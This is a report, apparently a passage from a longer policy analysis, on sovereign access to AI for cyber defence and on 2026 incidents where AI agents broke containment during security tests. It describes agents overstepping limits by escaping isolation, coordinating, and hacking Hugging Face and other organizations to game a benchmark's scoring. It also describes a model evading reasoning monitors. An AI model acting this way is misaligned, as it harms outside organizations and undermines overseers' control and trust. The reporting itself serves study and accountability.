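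The hardware to run one copy of Kimi K3 is affordable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, and 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the price per chip of a large training cluster, not including electricity and staff. The national estimate is much higher because a government would need many copies to search all its software.

Open-weight models have their own political risks, because the best ones are Chinese. China has proposed limits on exporting its strongest models, and the US has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to download and store the weights instead of renting the model from a hosting company that might have to withdraw it. They also recommend using at least two independent suppliers and regularly practicing the switch to the fallback.

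A stored model can't be suddenly withdrawn, but it becomes outdated. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC, citing AISI, puts open-weight models four to six months behind the leading ones. The gap would grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing new open-weight models. Even so, an older model may be adequate for much of the work. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* reports that British financial firms told their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that the benefit they got depended less on the model than on the tools, data and checks around it. Countries without a leading developer can build these themselves.

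Small countries can also share the cost. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 in xAI's Colossus 2 data center. The chips are imported, and European industry pays about twice the American price for electricity. The gigafactories are therefore a poor way to catch up with the leaders, though they are a reasonable way to run existing models.

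The United Arab Emirates has financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips, and Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February, according to the AI Governance Tracker. Partners in such projects should agree in advance who gets priority in an emergency, because they may all need the computers at the same time.

### Ordinary security work

After the Zero Energy test, Britain's NCSC told organizations to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet and to fix flaws within hours instead of days. It said they should replace or take offline any internet-facing system they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken into it. The agency also considers any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, Help Net Security reports. Peter Haigh of the NCSC acknowledged that only the urgency of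 the advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

Countries can do this work without a foreign government's permission, but it is hard to do as fast as the NCSC wants. A hospital can't restart its servers whenever a patch arrives. Automation would help, and Britain plans a national system of defensive AI agents called Cyber Shield. But defenders, unlike attackers, have to avoid breaking the systems they protect. Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, and warns organizations not to wait for AI agents to protect them.

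Preparation has been most detailed for banks. In May the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury told financial firms to be able to fix many software flaws quickly, including those in outside suppliers' software. *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* notes that this added no new expectations. In July the Bank of England set up a forum where firms with access to advanced models share what they learn with regulators and the NCSC. The forum could partly make up for unequal access if the lessons reach other firms.

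The Bank has also scheduled a December exercise in which authorities respond to several AI-related incidents at once, and its 2027 stress test will include an AI scenario. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that 88% of the financial firms surveyed expected AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. A stress test can show whether payments would continue while a bank repairs its systems, which matters whichever model the attackers used, but it can't stop an attack or restore a lost model.

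### The Paris Call

On November 9, six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). The leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary joined the meeting, but their countries did not sign, and neither did China.

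Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the signers promised to develop a shared way of evaluating advanced models and to warn each other about serious incidents, including cyberattacks. The warnings are most relevant to hacking. If OpenAI noticed someone using its model against Norwegian hospitals, quickly warning Oslo could save days. Developers are also supposed to be able to shut their models down when necessary, which is impossible for open-weight models.

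The declaration does not force anyone to do these things. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The published commitments also do not include a promise to keep supplying allies with models, so the Paris Call would not have prevented the June shutdown. Britain wants to pursue common standards when it leads the G20 in 2027, but President Trump has said he would resist attempts to restrain what he calls "super intelligence".

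### Are unpatched systems the bigger danger?

A skeptic could say that attention to foreign models distracts from a more ordinary problem. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's latest annual review began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of real accounts, or attacks on remote services. The agency's head, Richard Horne, says AI exploits weaknesses "tolerated for far too long" rather than creating new kinds of attack, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. Woodward and Rogoyski largely agree, and think a country with little money almost certainly gets more protection from basic security than from training a model.

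The incident figures are inconclusive because an attack on an internet-facing application may use a zero-day. The earlier model of the race between attackers and defenders gives a clearer answer. The table shows the chance that attackers with strong AI, searching at a rate of 1 a year, find a given flaw before users install a fix. The rates are again illustrative.

| What the software's maker can use | Fix takes a year | Fix takes three months |
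|---|---|---|
| A leading model (d = 1) | 82% | 61% |
| An older open-weight model (d = 0.5) | 88% | 74% |
| No strong AI (d = 0.1) | 97% | 93% |

A French hospital that runs Windows is in the top row even if France has no access to any American model, because Microsoft searches Windows for vulnerabilities. The hospital gains most by installing fixes sooner, so the skeptic is right about this kind of software, which is most of what many organizations use.

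American companies have little reason, and often no permission, to look for flaws in software that a country writes for itself, such as a tax system or a national health record. If the makers of that software lose all strong models, they fall to the bottom row, where installing fixes faster barely helps because attackers usually find the flaw first. An older open-weight model would recover more than half of what they lost. Britain has already used advanced models in two trials that helped find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

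The length of an interruption also matters. At a discovery rate of 1 a year, software makers who lose their model for 19 days fail to find about 5% of existing flaws that they would otherwise have found in that time, but they can look for them when the model returns. A country with a limited budget should therefore put faster patching first, then store an open-weight model to check software that nobody abroad will check.

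## Does the competition itself create security risks?

To find out how dangerous a model is, developers have to let it attack something, usually with its safeguards switched off. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had gone beyond such a test and broken into other organizations' systems. Competition could make these accidents more likely if it leads companies to test stronger models before they can contain them, but it could also make companies more careful if they learn from each other's mistakes.

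### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran the ExploitGym benchmark on several of its models. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some got around both restrictions. Over several days, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data to a public page.

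Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 20, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, and it announced this the next day.

OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

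The agents were trying to get a better score. Some of ExploitGym's flaws may be impossible to exploit, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI at first reported that they had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Most already had an answer that would have passed but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had got it too, so the attack gained them nothing.

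This was an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training had reinforced it. Other leading developers also train models by rewarding success, so they have reason to expect similar behavior.

The figures on scale are more reliable than the account of motive. The investigators had a copy of the main message board, but to judge motives they had to interpret about 1,300 very long transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit they considered whether their report might discourage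 other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions.

### Did the models go rogue?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complicated paths through a computer system. They object that much of the press, by reporting that the models had gone rogue, shifted the blame away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

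"Rogue" is a reasonable description of what many of the models did. KQED points out that OpenAI told them to hack, but not to break into another company. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorized and carried on anyway, while others refused to take part because they considered it unethical. The models could evidently recognize that they had gone beyond their task.

It doesn't follow that OpenAI was less responsible, and the company's own account contains strong evidence that it wasn't. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the August version of this system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also left out other protections that are included in the versions of its models that customers use. Restoring just some of these can make a model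 more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym.

One warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission during training. Another came in early July, when agents caused an outage. The security staff who responded did not know how significant the earlier behavior was. They fixed part of the problem, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests within days.

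Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on the terms on which companies release models. The attack supports their argument. Reviews under Executive Order 14409 are tied to a planned release, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so rules about release could not have prevented the attack.

Better containment may not be enough, according to researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Developers also need models that stop when they can't complete a task honestly. OpenAI built a test that combined ExploitGym's hardest tasks with tempting opportunities to attack nearby systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but models may behave differently in a long, real task than in a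 test designed to catch them.

Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to. OpenAI's main new protection depends on reading that reasoning, so it may become less effective as models improve.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. It blames a culture that puts growth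 and rapid development ahead of safety.

California's complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed private data on Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

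California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem. Its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". The attorney general accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the other incidents. No court has ruled on the claims. The warnings in May and the missing monitoring support the charge of carelessness, but they don't show that any carelessness was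 due to haste.

### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Anthropic found that six runs, across three incidents, had led to unauthorized access to other organizations. That is about one run in 23,500, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect this to happen several times.

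The table compares these incidents with those at OpenAI, Meta and Britain's AISI. It draws on Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Whose test | How the models reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited an unknown flaw | Broke into Hugging Face and, separately, part of OpenAI's own research network |
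| Anthropic, with the outside evaluator Irregular | Someone had misconfigured the test | Gained access to the systems of three organizations |
| Meta | Someone had misconfigured the test | Hacked one company |
| AISI, testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 | AISI had deliberately given the model access | Took unauthorized actions on the live internet |

In the AISI incident, a model also did things its tester had not authorized, even though AISI does not sell models or compete with developers. Some of the risk therefore comes from testing capable models, even without competition. Competition may add to this risk by increasing the number of tests and giving companies less time to prepare for them.

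Meta gave few details of what its model had done. It disclosed the incident on the same day that it previewed Muse Code, a programming agent meant to compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's (WUWM, 2026). The incident evidently didn't delay the preview, though it is unclear whether the two involved the same model.

In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and urged federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure. Unlike voluntary caution, following shared rules would not cause a company to fall behind less careful American rivals.

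### Does competition make developers less careful?

Developers have the same reason to underinvest in safe testing as in protecting their weights. A developer that stops testing loses time to its rivals, while much of the benefit goes to companies that might otherwise have been attacked, such as Hugging Face. The temptation to underinvest is stronger when rivals are close behind.

Anthropic's record fits this reasoning in part. The Next Web reports that the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February 2026. Pausing puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when its competitors keep going, so competition is a natural explanation for the decision. But two months later Anthropic still gave up potential sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the general public, although this was a smaller sacrifice than halting development.

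After the July attack, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, the training that rewards success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* rightly says that the pause was only partial. Smaller training runs continued, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, more than five weeks after it disclosed its role in the attack. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

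OpenAI delayed Astra for a different reason. On August 7, it concluded it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Its own framework required it to slow development until it had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model on September 3. The company followed its own rule even though the rule did not bind its rivals, but it also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

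These delays carried little competitive risk. Leads in hacking ability have lasted four or five months, and a two-week halt took up about a tenth of that time. OpenAI also had good reason to expect that Astra would put it ahead of Anthropic. It had other reasons to slow down, since a second attack would have invited lawsuits and regulation. The episode shows that competition doesn't rule out a pause of a few weeks after a public failure. It is weak evidence of what a company would do if it were behind, or if making a model safe took a year.

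Anthropic may have paused too. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says Anthropic's incidents led to a temporary halt in training, but does not give the length of the halt.

Rivals also influenced each other for the better. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* explains that Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then encouraged other developers to search their own records. Disclosing a failure probably harms a company less once its main competitor has admitted a worse one. But OpenAI had little choice about its announcement, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement.

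### What has cooperation produced?

The oldest channel between the rivals is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress in June that, in nearly three years, the members had agreed to share information about threats, flaws and worrying abilities. The Forum had also allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluation, and published guidance on making AI agents secure. Most of the information is shared privately, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sharing has prevented any attacks.

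The guidance did not prevent the summer's incidents. It identifies the environment an agent runs in as a place where firm technical limits can contain the damage when a model misbehaves. Within two months of Meserole's testimony, three of the Forum's six members had disclosed failures of this kind of containment. The companies knew in principle what to do, but nobody outside them was checking whether they did it.

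After the June export order, Anthropic and other companies proposed a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. It had not become an agreed standard by September 1, when OpenAI was still working with industry partners to define a common rating system.

On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others signed an open letter. It set no deadlines and committed no money, so the signers can't be held to much. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement on cryptography in December was more substantial because it confirmed actual discoveries.

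None of these efforts commits a company to slow down if its rivals do. Competition law may be one obstacle. Meserole said that developers need clearer guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export rules. Agreeing to delay products together would raise a much harder antitrust question than exchanging warnings, so developers that want a joint pause may need the government to authorize or require it.
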